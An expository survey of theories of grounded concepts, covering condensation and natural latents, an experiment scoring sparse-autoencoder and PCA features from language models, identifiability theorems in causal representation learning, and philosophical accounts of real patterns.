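A condensation is perfect if every question costs exactly the entropy of its answer. Eisenstat proved that this happens if and only if two conditions hold:

- Every given variable in a latent's scope determines that latent by itself.
- Each latent depends on the others only through the latents with broader scopes. Once someone knows those broader latents, the only others that can reveal anything more about it are the ones with narrower scopes inside its own.

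The building with four sensors meets both conditions, although it has no natural latent when each sensor is a separate observable. Its perfect condensation has the heating at scope {1, 2} and the alarm at scope {3, 4}.

Some data have no perfect condensation, or even a nearly perfect one. Suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end and is on whenever the switches are in different positions. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, then any two of the three facts (the two switch positions and the state of the light) are independent, but together they determine the third. In a perfect condensation, a latent shared between two facts would have to be a function of each, and the only functions two independent variables share are constants. Each fact must therefore be stored separately, so answering a question about all three requires reading 3 bits, although the answer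 contains only 2 bits of information. The theory has no efficient way to store a relationship that appears only among three variables taken together, even when the concepts involved are as sound as that of a light switch.

In other cases the score misses the minimum by a small amount. The excess can be written as a sum of two errors:

χ(B) − H(X_B) = D + H(Y_B* | X_B)

Y_B* is all the latents someone reads to answer B. D is the KL divergence of the latents' actual distribution from one in which each latent depends only on the broader ones. The other term is the uncertainty about the latents that remains once someone knows the answer. These errors play the same roles as the mediation and redundancy errors Wentworth and Lorell use for a single latent.

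The bent coins show how the excess shrinks with more data. With two single tosses as the given variables and the identity of the coin at scope {1, 2}, a question about one toss takes 1.47 bits, although the entropy of its answer is only 1 bit. Storing the raw tosses would take fewer bits for that question. With two batches of ten tosses, a question about one batch takes 5.69 bits, only 0.003 more than the entropy of its answer. A question about both batches takes 10.38 bits, and storing the raw batches would take nearly a bit more. The clusters of points also have a good condensation, because even one point gives a fairly accurate estimate of its cluster's centre.

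Gillen and Chiang compare that condensation with other models of the same points. A model that generates the points one at a time, each depending on all the earlier ones, scores perfectly on a question about all 36, but a question about the last point alone requires reading all the earlier points. A neural network that generates all the points at once from a single random vector also does well only on the full question. All these models could predict equally well, so the score depends on how a model organises its information as well as on how well it predicts.

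### What two good condensations share

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same given variables. Eisenstat proved that for any scope A, Alice's latent at A is a function of Bob's latents at A and all broader scopes, and vice versa. Alice's latents at A and all broader scopes, taken together, therefore contain the same information as Bob's.

Individual latents below the top level need not match. In the three-token example, Alice's latent for token 1 could encode whether the word is in {*cat*, *hammer*} or {*dog*, *saw*}, while Bob's could encode whether it is in {*cat*, *saw*} or {*dog*, *hammer*}. Each takes one bit and, combined with the topic, gives the exact word, so both condensations are perfect. But Alice's bit alone gives no information about Bob's. The theorem guarantees that they share the topic and the combination of topic and word choice, but not that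 they divide the combination in the same way. Bob's categories resemble Goodman's "grue", and the score does not favor Alice's over them.

A more general result, the objectivity theorem, covers condensations that are not perfect. It uses several sets of given variables, B₁ to B_k, which we can call patches. If Y_A is one of Alice's latents and Z* is all of Bob's latents whose scopes overlap every patch, then

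H(Y_A | Z*) ≤ Σ H(Y_A | X_Bⱼ) + Σ Iⱼ

The first sum adds up the uncertainty about Alice's latent that each patch leaves by itself. The second sum runs from j = 2 to k and measures how far Bob's latents fall short of the required independence. Iⱼ is the mutual information between Bob's latents that overlap all the earlier patches and those that overlap patch j, given the latents that belong to both groups.

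The proof repeats the argument that a mediator determines every redund. If two patches each determine Alice's latent, and Bob's latents for the two patches are connected only through those that overlap both, then the overlapping latents must determine Alice's. Each additional patch narrows the set of Bob's latents further. In a perfect condensation, every variable in A can be its own patch, and the only latents that overlap all these patches are those at A or broader scopes, which gives the exact theorem.

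The choice of patches matters when the data are noisy. Suppose the given variables are twenty tosses of one bent coin, and Alice has filed the coin's identity under all of them. With each toss as a separate patch, the first sum is about 9.4 bits, too large to be a useful limit on a latent that contains 1 bit. With two patches of ten tosses, the sum is about 0.005 bits. The guarantee is then nearly exact, but it covers a larger set of Bob's latents, including any whose scope has at least one toss from each half.

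Storing raw data is not a counterexample to the theorem because of the second sum. If Bob stores each raw token separately, none of his latents overlaps both token 1 and token 2, so Z* is empty and leaves one bit of uncertainty about the topic. This is consistent with the theorem because Bob's latents for the two tokens still share one bit that nothing above them explains, so I₂ equals 1.

*Condensation and Relevance* explains that the two agents must already share the given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. They have to agree that these variables exist, but not on every question about them. They also have to assign the same probabilities to the variables, as in the theorem about natural latents, so small disagreements about rare events can still lead to different concepts.

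According to *Condensation*, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's approach aims for too much objectivity, and he wanted to explain how agents can share concepts without assuming that one description of the world is correct. The mathematics doesn't reflect this difference, because when a perfect condensation exists, the correct latents are unique apart from relabelling and how lower-level information is divided up.

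### Converting between natural latents and condensations

In March 2026, Gillen and Chiang showed that each theory's latents can be converted into the other's.

To convert a natural latent into a condensation, we file the latent at the scope containing all the observables, file each observable at its own scope, and leave every other scope empty. No question then takes more bits to answer than the entropy of its answer plus the mediation and redundancy errors. For the two cameras, the lamp goes at scope {1, 2} and each picture at its own scope. A question about both pictures takes 3 bits to answer, the minimum.

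Conversely, one condensation can contain many natural latents. For any group of given variables, we can collect all the latents whose scopes include at least two of them. Together, these latents approximately satisfy mediation and the weaker form of redundancy, which allows any one observable to be missing. For the four sensors, this gives the pair of facts about the heating and the alarm.

The usual, stricter kind of natural latent also requires that the group have almost no structure shared by only some of its members. When this holds, the latents whose scopes contain the whole group form a natural latent. Sensors 1 and 2 meet this condition, and their natural latent is the heating. The four sensors together do not meet it, because the heating concerns only two of them.

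The theorem that natural latents are unique is a special case of the agreement theorem. If two latents are natural over the same observables, each can be assigned to the broadest scope of a condensation. No scope is broader, so each latent must determine the other.

Condensation therefore removes one of the choices that made the natural latent test unreliable. Nobody has to divide the four sensors into two groups beforehand, because the scopes show which sensors belong together. But someone still has to choose the given variables. If an engineer had wired sensors 1 and 3 to one gauge and sensors 2 and 4 to another, each gauge would show both facts, and the best condensation would have a single two-bit latent with no separate concepts of heating and alarm.

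### Scoring a single image or string

Entropy is defined for a probability distribution, but often there is only one object to describe, such as a particular photograph. An algorithmic version of condensation replaces entropy with the length of computer programs. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a simple form in which a top program can look up other strings in a list, and the program and strings together must reproduce all the data. To score a question, we delete as many strings as possible while still getting the right answer, then add up the lengths of what remains.

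The example is a picture of two red squares on a black background. A good model would have a string for the general idea of a red square, one for each particular square, one for the background colour, and a top program that combines them. A question about one red pixel scores badly because it needs the top program, the general idea and the particular square. A question about all the pixels of that square needs the same three strings, but their total length is close to the minimum for that question. Using the concept of a square is therefore efficient only for questions that cover enough of the square.

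This version has a flaw that the probabilistic one avoids. A random string of 1,000 bits, 70% of them ones, could ideally be compressed to about 881 bits. A condensation should have one latent for the 70% and another for each bit, but no latent string can be shorter than one bit, so the latents for the bits already take up 1,000. Storing the fact that ones are more common therefore saves nothing, and the best model either drops it or stores bits in groups. Grouping improves the score for questions about many bits, but answering a question about a single bit then requires reading a whole group.

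Eisenstat has an unpublished solution in which the top program assigns a probability to each possible value of the other strings, and each string then has a code length of −log₂ of its probability. *Condensation and Relevance* suggests something similar, with an alphabet whose symbols count as different lengths, but leaves the details open. A published sketch of a more careful algorithmic theory proves the agreement result for two small examples, but not in general.

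### Kirchner's experiment on language models

Eisenstat's paper defines a good condensation but doesn't give a procedure for finding one. In April 2026, Kirchner published what appears to be the first attempt to compute the score for concepts from trained networks.

Kirchner first trained a tiny four-layer transformer on the three-token data. A linear probe recovered the topic from the network's activity with 100% accuracy, but this didn't show which tokens the concept was about. Assigning each feature to every token the network has read so far would give all features the same scope. Deleting the feature and checking which predictions get worse identifies only tokens 2 and 3, because the network has to predict token 1 before it has any information about the topic. This method leads to the misfiled model in the table. Kirchner instead assigned each feature to the tokens with which it had mutual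 information, which gave all three tokens and a perfect score.

The main experiment used 50,000 short stretches of text for each dataset. Kirchner ran them through a network and recorded its activity at the last token. Three methods then extracted a few hundred features from the activity:

- a sparse autoencoder (SAE);
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activity varies most;
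- a set of random directions, as a control.

Kirchner turned each feature into a yes-or-no concept that was "on" for a fixed percentage of the texts, assigned it a scope, and kept the most informative ones. The score was the number of bits these concepts saved compared with storing only the raw tokens. Kirchner tried many percentages and reported the best score for each method.

The first dataset was artificial, with eight tokens and seven planted concepts arranged as a tree. One concept was about all eight tokens, two were about four tokens each, and four were about adjacent pairs. Each concept was active 15% of the time. The SAE's score was 86% of the way to that of the planted concepts, far better than PCA or random directions. It did best when its features were on for 15% of the texts, although nobody had supplied that rate.

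The second dataset was the first eight words of children's stories. SAE features again scored highest, followed by PCA and then random directions, but the gaps were smaller. This order held for both a small four-layer transformer and GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The SAE's best feature responded to the opening "once upon a time there was a", which is informative about all eight words. PCA's best feature was about one token, showing whether the last word was a function word such as "the" or "to".

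The results were different in a test of copying, where PCA clearly won. Each text contained five random words followed by a repeat of the first, and the network was supposed to continue with the second. GPT-2 small did this correctly 75% of the time. The shared concept was the identity of the first word, with scope {1, 6}. There were 50 possible words, and each method could use four yes-or-no concepts. The SAE used each one to detect a single word, such as "gym" or "pen", so its four concepts together provided less than 0.6 bits of information about the word. PCA's four concepts were each on for about a fifth of the words, so they could provide up to 2.9 bits. With only eight possible words, PCA's lead shrank in proportion.

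Kirchner concluded that the score measures how well the form of the extracted features matches the form of the shared concepts. An SAE suits rare yes-or-no concepts, but it splits a choice among 50 words into many separate features. The PCA result also helps to address the concern that the experiment was circular. The experiment used mutual information to assign scopes and then rewarded features that had mutual information with many tokens, but the SAE's features in the copying test scored worse than PCA's despite having at least as much mutual information.

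No method gained anything on random twelve-token passages from the open web, where every score was within about 0.1 bits of storing the raw tokens. Such text contains concepts, but the third token of a random passage has no regular relationship to the seventh, so tokens were a poor choice of given variables. Phrases or clauses might work better. Gains were also close to zero on two datasets where Kirchner expected none, one made from templates with independently filled blanks and one of two-digit sums that GPT-2 could not solve.

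The rankings stayed the same when Kirchner varied the settings, but the exact scores depended on about a dozen choices. Turning features into yes-or-no concepts also discarded much of their information. Longer texts would be harder to test because each additional token doubles the number of possible scopes.

The experiment did not test the agreement theorem. Kirchner suggested training two SAEs from different random starting points and checking whether their best concepts and scopes matched, but nobody appears to have published that comparison. They could easily differ, because SAEs trained on identical data often learn noticeably different features. So far, the experiment is evidence that the score can rank methods sensibly, but not that well-scoring features are concepts every good model would share.

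### Almost perfect condensation

In July 2026, Eisenstat proposed conditions that real data might be more likely to meet. An almost perfect condensation has a limited number of latents. Any sufficiently large part of a latent's scope must nearly determine the latent, but a single variable need not. The latents must also be approximately independent given the broader latents they share.

Eisenstat's example is a set of dice with unknown biases. Each observation is the sum from rolling two of the dice once, and each die is used in many observations. One sum gives little information about either die, so the condensation can't be perfect, but many sums together give a good estimate of each die's bias.

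Eisenstat expects theorems to show that such models agree more strongly if their scopes are "well-separated", meaning that any two scopes differ by enough variables. The latents of two well-separated models should match one to one. If only one model is well-separated, each of its latents should match a group of latents in the other. If neither is, each latent in one model should still be determined by a few in the other. Eisenstat described these results in July without publishing full statements or proofs.

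There are few realistic examples so far, and Eisenstat calls the dice example somewhat artificial. Structures of similar size are particularly hard to handle. Suppose a model of a photograph has a latent for the shape of a tree and another for the shape of one branch. To show that another model's branch concept isn't needed to recover the tree, we must be able to work out the tree's shape from points outside the branch. This is easy if the branch is tiny, but a large branch makes up much of the tree's shape, so the remaining points may not be enough.

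Agreement can weaken when structure exists at every scale, as in a random walk. Each step goes left or right at random, and the given variables are the positions after each step. Alice might use the position halfway through the walk as her broadest latent, then the positions halfway through each half, and so on. Bob might divide each interval at a slightly different point. Both models satisfy the independence condition exactly, but Alice's halfway position isn't in Bob's model. A few of Bob's latents determine it approximately, so good models contain similar concepts, but no single concept has to appear in all of them.

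The definition also contains many thresholds that Eisenstat regards as somewhat arbitrary. The same small number limits several errors, and counting variables is a crude way to measure how informative they are. For example, the colours of 100 neighbouring points reveal less about the shape of a region than the colours of 100 scattered ones. Eisenstat suggests replacing the count with a rule about which sets of points cover a scope well enough. Someone would then have to supply that rule, and Eisenstat would like the choice of rule to be approximately unique.

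Eisenstat also asked how these conditions relate to the original score. Later work showed that if the score for every question is close to the minimum, the conditions on recovering latents and on independence both hold approximately. The converse requires the stronger condition that even small questions nearly determine the latents they involve. A model can therefore meet Eisenstat's new conditions and still score badly on small questions, as in the dice example when the question is about a single sum.

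## Identifiability theorems: when data reveal the variables that produced them

We need only the observables and their probabilities to test for a natural latent or score a condensation. Causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, also assumes that some true latents Z produced the data X through an unknown mixing function f, so that X = f(Z). For example, Z could be the size and brightness of a ball, and X a photograph of it. Researchers then try to prove that anyone who fits the data well enough must recover Z.

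Nobody could recover Z exactly, because photographs don't show whether size comes first in the list of latents or whether its unit is centimetres or inches. The latents are identifiable if all models that satisfy the assumptions and fit the data have the same latents, apart from harmless differences like these. The proofs usually assume unlimited data and a perfect fit.

### Two factors that the data cannot separate

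Suppose size S and brightness B are independent, and each follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1. Alice uses S and B as her latents. Bob uses two blends of them:

U = (S + B)/√2 and V = (S − B)/√2

Bob has rotated the axes of a plot of size against brightness by 45 degrees. The cloud of points is circular and looks the same from every angle, so U and V are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. Bob produces photographs by converting U and V back into S and B and then applying Alice's mixing function. The two models are empirically equivalent, but in Bob's, raising U alone makes the ball both larger and brighter.

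The same thing happens with any number of Gaussian latents and a linear mixing function. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, describe the case X = GZ, where G is a matrix. The distribution of X depends only on GGᵀ, and rotating the latents leaves that product unchanged.

Rotation is easier to detect if the factors aren't Gaussian. Suppose S and B are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that the cloud is a square. U reaches its maximum of √2 only when S and B both equal 1, which forces V to be 0. U and V are therefore dependent, so a learner looking for independent latents will reject them. This search is called independent component analysis (ICA). In 1994 Pierre Comon proved that it recovers linearly mixed non-Gaussian latents, up to order and scale.

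The result doesn't extend to nonlinear mixing. Bob can stretch each evenly spread variable until it is Gaussian, rotate the pair, and squeeze the results back into the range from −1 to 1. This gives two new independent, evenly spread variables, each of which depends on both size and brightness. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that nonlinear ICA has no unique solution in general. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that any two or more independent continuous latents can be replaced in infinitely many ways that fit the data equally well, with every new latent depending on every old one.

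They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets, using six methods designed to separate the underlying factors. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the successful runs without labels for the true factors.

Noise creates another ambiguity. Suppose a warning light is on half the time. In one model, the light is on exactly when a door is open. In another, the door is open three quarters of the time, but the light comes on in only two thirds of those cases. Both models correctly predict how often the light is on. When the light is off, however, the first implies that the door is closed, while the second gives even odds that it is open. Squires and Ravikumar use the same probabilities to show that two models can fit the same data and still extract different concepts from it.

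### What restores uniqueness

The 2025 review *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* explains that uniqueness requires limits on the mixing function, the distribution of the latents, or both. Many of these limits concern how the latents change between conditions, so they require data from more than one condition.

The condition can be an auxiliary variable, such as the time of day or a class label. Suppose size and brightness both have variance 1 at noon, but the variance of brightness rises to 4 at dusk. Bob's U and V are independent at noon but have a correlation of −0.6 at dusk. If the latents must be independent at both times and the mixing is linear, only size and brightness qualify, up to order and scale. If both variances had risen to 4, the change would not have helped, because the cloud would still have been circular. In 2019 Hyvärinen and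 colleagues proved a similar result for nonlinear mixing, provided the auxiliary variable changes the latents in enough different ways. Theorems of this kind typically need 2n + 1 conditions to recover n latents.

Assuming independence is wrong if one latent affects another, as when a larger ball catches more light. Researchers can then intervene on the latents. In 2023 Chandler Squires and others proved that for linear models, one perfect intervention per latent is sufficient for identifiability and, in the worst case, necessary. A perfect intervention cuts the latent off from its usual causes. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) drops the requirement to target single latents and relies instead on sufficiently varied changes between environments. The whole causal graph can then be recovered, but a recovered latent may still be mixed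 with some of its direct causes.

Sparsity can also restore uniqueness. Suppose one lamp lights the left half of a room and another lights the right half. Alice's two latents are the brightnesses of the lamps, so each affects one half. If Bob rotates them, each of his latents affects both halves. Choosing the model with the fewest connections between latents and halves of the room therefore selects Alice's.

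Another option is to restrict the mixing function. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, assume that it roughly preserves distances, so that small changes in the latents produce proportionate changes in the data. They trained ordinary autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it, and applied linear ICA to the compressed version. On four image data sets with known factors, this raised the average score for how well each latent tracked a single factor from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best specialised method. But they used the known factors to choose the training settings, so the experiment doesn't show how to recognise a good model without labels.

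### Recovering a concept from filtered data

A network may have thousands of latents when we care about only a few concepts. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, define a concept as a linear function of the latents, so all images with the same value of a concept lie on a flat surface in the space of latents. They ask what someone can recover from a general data set and several others filtered by concept.

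Suppose we have a large set of photographs of cars. We judge the redness of each photograph, then make one smaller set from those we judge to be 2 and another from those we judge to be 5. Our judgements contain Gaussian errors with variance 1. We write r for a photograph's true redness. The proof for this single concept takes four steps.

1. Compare how common the photograph is in the first filtered set and in the general set. The logarithm of this ratio is −(r − 2)²/2 plus a constant. The distribution of the general set cancels out, however complicated it is.
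2. For the second filtered set, the logarithm is −(r − 5)²/2 plus a constant.
3. Subtract the first from the second. The squares cancel, leaving 3r plus a constant.
4. The ratios depend only on the data, so any other model of this form that fits all three sets must give the same result. Its own version of redness, r′, must therefore be r multiplied by a number and shifted.

The general theorem covers n concepts and makes these assumptions:

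- The mixing function is differentiable and never maps two different sets of latents to the same observation.
- The concepts are linearly independent, so none is a weighted sum of the others.
- The errors in filtering are Gaussian.
- The filtered sets are varied enough that the squares can be cancelled without losing any concept.
- For any two concepts, some set is filtered by the first but not the second.

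The data then determine every concept's value up to order, rescaling and a shift. The proof again compares logarithms of ratios, then takes derivatives and solves the resulting linear equations. It typically needs n + 2 data sets for n concepts, including the general one. Five concepts therefore require seven data sets even if the model has 1,000 latents, whereas recovering all the latents would usually take about 1,000 data sets.

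Rajendran and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two to four concepts and three to eight latent variables. They trained a network to distinguish each filtered set from the general one. Averaged over five runs, the mean correlation between the recovered and true concepts ranged from 0.86 to 0.98.

Their second experiment used LLaMA, a language model with seven billion parameters. They computed a direction from pairs of true and false answers, giving more weight to pairs that resembled the current question, and added it to the model's activity. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for the best earlier method they tried and 25.8% for a random direction. This is modest evidence that the direction is useful, but it doesn't test the theorem, because the experiment assumed that LLaMA already represented truthfulness linearly.

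The theorem also places few restrictions on what counts as a concept. If we filtered photographs of the ball by the sum of its size and brightness, the same proof would show that we can recover Bob's U. The data determine a concept in this setting because somebody used that concept to select the data. Rajendran and colleagues don't claim that their latents are the mechanism that produced the data, so we can't use the theorem to decide whether redness is a better concept than U.

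### Comparing classes

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, use ordinary class labels instead of filters. In their example, sharks and turtles both live in the ocean, but sharks are predators with sleek bodies and turtles have shells. Comparing the two classes separates the concepts found only in sharks from those found in turtles, and vice versa. It doesn't separate "predator" from "sleek body", because sharks have both and turtles have neither.

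Separating every concept requires more diverse classes. For each concept, at least one class must have it, and a group of other classes must lack it but together have all the remaining concepts. "Predator" would meet this condition if we added a sleek, plant-eating fish. Turtles and this fish together cover the shell, the sleek body and the ocean, but neither is a predator in this example. If every concept meets the condition, the theorem implies that each can be recovered up to order and an invertible change of scale.

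The theorem doesn't require linear concepts or a particular distribution, but the mixing function must be smooth and reversible, and training must favor the model with the fewest links between classes and concepts. The concepts must also be independent within each class, which often isn't true. Among adult dogs, for instance, taller animals tend to be heavier. Zheng and colleagues also note that their condition fails for dog breeds that all share the same features, such as barking and fur.

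In ten trials on artificial data, Zheng and colleagues' method recovered the concepts more accurately when the data met the conditions than when they didn't. They also applied it to five sets of real images. Changing a single recovered latent made a pullover's sleeves longer or a boot's heel higher. These data sets don't record the true concepts, so they judged the results by looking at the images. Some concepts in photographs of faces remained mixed together.

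### Concept modulation models

The proofs about auxiliary variables, interventions and filtered data have a common structure, which Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, describe in general terms. An attribute, such as a time of day or an intervention, determines the distribution of the latent concepts, and the concepts produce the data. The central quantity is the attribute potential,

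log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀)

which measures how much more likely the concept values c are under attribute a than under a reference attribute a₀. In the example of the cars, it is the logarithm of the ratio in the first two steps of the proof.

Yi and colleagues prove that if two models agree on the data for every observed attribute, some translation between their concepts preserves all the attribute potentials. Proving identifiability then requires showing that only harmless translations preserve them. If the attributes vary too little for full identifiability, the theorem still gives a partial result. In one family of models with three latents, attributes that move the distribution along only two directions determine the concepts along those two, up to a linear change and a shift, but not along the third.

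The same method shows when a model can predict conditions nobody has observed. Suppose researchers can apply any combination of ten treatments to cells, and the treatments affect the concepts only individually and in pairs. Two models that agree on the untreated cells, the ten single treatments and the 45 pairs must agree on all 1,024 combinations. So if a model fits those 56 conditions perfectly but fails on a combination of three treatments, at least one assumption is wrong. Yi and colleagues report no experiments, and their theory does not cover interventions that fix a latent at an exact value.

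### What the theorems take for granted

An identifiability theorem can serve as a test of whether a concept is grounded. Given the data and a class of permitted models, a concept passes if every permitted model that fits the data determines it. This test rejects Bob's U when the data include both noon and dusk and the latents must be independent at both times. But the result depends heavily on which models are permitted.

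Suppose Alice knows that the box holds two bent coins but doesn't know how they are bent. The results of two tosses would also fit a box from which someone draws a two-headed coin with probability 0.39 and otherwise a coin that lands heads with probability 0.18. A third toss distinguishes the boxes, because the chance of three heads is 0.365 for the original box and 0.394 for the other. Three tosses are enough to determine any two coins and how often each is drawn. But if the box might hold three coins, many different boxes fit the results of three tosses equally well, and so does Bob's model, which has no hidden coin. The theorem excludes these alternatives by assumption.

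Nelson and colleagues distinguish two properties that researchers often conflate. Statistical identifiability means that separately trained models learn the same representation, up to simple transformations. Structural identifiability means that the representation also matches the latents that produced the data. As they point out, the second property makes sense only if we assume that such latents exist. Without a restriction on what counts as a true latent, Newman's objection applies again, because many sets of variables can have the required structure. The translation theorem for natural latents doesn't assume that true latents exist, since it compares two agents' latents without supposing that either agent is right.

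*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) sets a more limited standard that is easier to meet. It treats learned latents as measurements, like instrument readings, and calls them valid for a causal question if using them in place of the true variables gives the same answer. A blended latent could be good enough for one question but not another. The definition still refers to the true variables, however.

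*Position* (2026) audited ten papers on the inside of neural networks. None had a section on the assumptions needed to identify a cause. Six discussed some of these assumptions, and four stated none. The sample was small and hand-picked, so it can't show how common such omissions are.

### Testing the assumptions

Defenders of these theorems can reply that the data could refute some of the assumptions. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) defines a testable implication of a hypothesis as a restriction on the observed data that holds in every model satisfying the hypothesis. The hypothesis is false if the data violate the restriction, but it may still be false if they satisfy it, because models in which the hypothesis is false can satisfy the restriction too.

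The number of conditions we observe can determine whether the independence assumption is testable. Suppose the data are Gaussian and come only from noon and dusk. A standard result in linear algebra guarantees that some pair of latents will be uncorrelated at both times, so the method would return two "independent factors" even if size and brightness were strongly related at dusk. With a third condition, such as fog, there may be no pair uncorrelated in all three, so the assumption can fail the test. Finding such a pair is evidence for the assumption but not proof.

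*Linear Independent Component Analysis via Optimal Transport* (2026) gives a test for interventions in linear models. Identifiability proofs often assume that each intervention changes how just one latent variable depends on the others, which corresponds to changing one row of a matrix. The method estimates this matrix in each environment and counts the rows that changed, without knowing the true latents. When the researchers deliberately violated the assumption, the method still identified 83% of the intervention targets, so a moderate violation need not ruin the results. The count can also be wrong because an algorithm failed to find the latents, which is why an older algorithm returned 3.18 changed rows in one condition.

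A failed test usually counts against a group of assumptions together. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) uses data from several environments to look for hidden common causes. If its test fails, that shows only that at least one of its assumptions is false, and the problem could be a badly specified statistical model. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* describes an assumption about hospital records that the data can neither confirm nor refute on its own, although they can show that it and another assumption are not both true.

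*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows how testing a causal model with interventions can become circular, although it seems more direct. In the paper's example, Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes as well. Sofia replies that Omar must have intervened on A too, and she accepts an experiment as a valid test only when A stays the same. Under this rule, every causal model that fits the original observations passes, including one in which B causes A.

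By one impossibility theorem, no rule for matching real actions to interventions in a model can have four attractive properties without becoming circular. The same work describes five rules that avoid circularity by giving up some of those properties. The problem is worse for learned latents, because there may be no independent way to tell which latent an action changed. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as an intervention before they see the results.

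The most direct check is to apply the methods to a real system whose causes are known. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a light tunnel with a camera at one end. They controlled five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, and the angles of two polarising filters. A network trained with labels could recover all five from the images, so the images contained the necessary information. Gamella and colleagues then tested three causal representation learning methods, choosing the inputs to match each method's assumptions about the latent variables.

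- The first method used 60,000 images from six environments, five of which each involved an intervention on one input. The mean correlation between recovered and true inputs was only 0.285. On images from a noise-free simulator it was 0.891, which suggests that the method depends on its assumption of a mixing function without noise.
- The second looked for causes shared by different instruments. It recovered the colours from the images and light sensors. It failed to recover the angles of the filters from the images and angle sensors, even though the sensor readings were almost exact copies of the angles.
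- The third used sequences of images and was told which input had changed at each step. It failed on both real and simulated images.

The third method's failure on simulated images shows that real-world noise wasn't its only problem. The simulator may have violated another assumption, or training may not have found the solution that is unique under the theorem. Gamella and colleagues searched widely over training settings and consulted the developers of two of the methods, but could not fully explain the failures. They consider failure on such a simple system a warning about harder ones, though success would not guarantee that a method works elsewhere.

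## Compression and prediction as tests of real structure

Identifiability theorems assume that true latents produced the data. Another approach drops that assumption and counts a concept as grounded if it shortens the description of the data, or if nobody can predict the data as well without it. Compression and prediction are linked because a model that gives an observation probability *p* can encode it in about −log₂ *p* bits. Alice's model of the bent coins encodes a pair of tosses in 1.68 bits on average, compared with 2 bits for a plain record. Bob's model assigns the same probabilities, so it saves the same amount. The saving shows that the tosses contain a pattern, but not that the pattern involves a hidden coin.

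### Dennett's bar codes

*Real Patterns*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), uses compression to define when a pattern is real. His example is six frames printed by the same program, each a grid of 900 black and white dots. The program filled each row with alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, making five black bars, and then added a different amount of noise to each frame.

Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. One can instead send the rule for the bars and a list of the dots that break it. If noise flips each dot with a given probability, an efficient list has about the following length.

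| Frame | Share of dots flipped | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 |
| B | 10% | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 730 |
| E | 33% | 823 |
| F | 50% | 900 |

By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The bars are real in frame D, and also in frame E if the rule takes fewer than 77 bits to state. In frame F, they do not shorten the description. The name "F" does not count as a short description of that frame, because a system with a name for every possible frame would need names 900 bits long.

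Dennett thought that the same data can support more than one pattern. Suppose Jones bets on the next dot using the bars alone and accepts many errors. Brown, who has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, uses a much more laborious rule and makes fewer errors, but both can get rich. Dennett argued that two schemes could disagree about which parts of the data are noise and each win some of the bets, with no deeper fact to settle which is right. A concept can therefore be real in Dennett's sense even if another successful model lacks it, so his criterion is weaker than a test of groundedness.

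### Ladyman and Ross's stricter version

Any large data set contains many patterns, and McAllister has asked how to tell which of them are evidence of a phenomenon. Compression may also be the wrong measure. Dennett treated a simple high-level model as a compressed record of a system's detailed behaviour, but *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the way data scientists work undermines this justification. The gas laws, for instance, are useful even though nobody could recover the positions of the molecules from them.

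James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter criterion in 2007. Ladyman's *Patterns All The Way Up* restates it as the claim that a real pattern is something that figures indispensably in projectible generalisations that predict and explain the world. A generalisation is projectible if it extends to cases beyond the ones that suggested it. An accidental run of ten heads allows a shorter record of those tosses but doesn't help predict the next ten.

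Ladyman adds that a real object shows up in more than one kind of measurement. Physicists accepted atoms once several unrelated methods gave the same value for Avogadro's number, which relates the mass of a substance to its number of molecules. This resembles the redundancy condition on natural latents, which requires that one can infer the latent from each observable alone. For the same reason, Ladyman thinks one of Dennett's favourite examples, the gliders in the Game of Life, is misleading. In the game, a simple rule switches the cells of a grid on and off, and gliders are small shapes that travel across it. Predicting with gliders is much easier than calculating every cell, but the grid is the only evidence for them, whereas temperature appears in many unrelated settings.

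"Indispensably" is harder to apply. Craig's theorem shows that theoretical terms are always dispensable if the aim is only to derive observations. The word therefore has to mean something like "indispensable to a compact theory", which again raises the question of how to measure compactness.

### What training selects a model for

In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) apply the idea of real patterns to trained networks. They treat training as a search for compact rules that connect inputs to outputs. On this view, training selects a model for capturing the patterns in its data, not for its answers to particular examples.

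Their illustration is a network that detects breast cancer metastases in small images of lymph node tissue. They trained it on slides from one Dutch hospital and tested it on new slides from that hospital and a second one, which stains its slides differently. The network ranked an image with a metastasis above one without 98% of the time at the first hospital and 94% at the second. The first hospital's staining is a real pattern by Dennett's standard, because it helps to compress the images. Success at the second hospital suggests that the network also relies on something the two hospitals share, presumably the look of the cancer. New slides from the first hospital could not have shown this, since a network that relied on the staining would do just as well on them.

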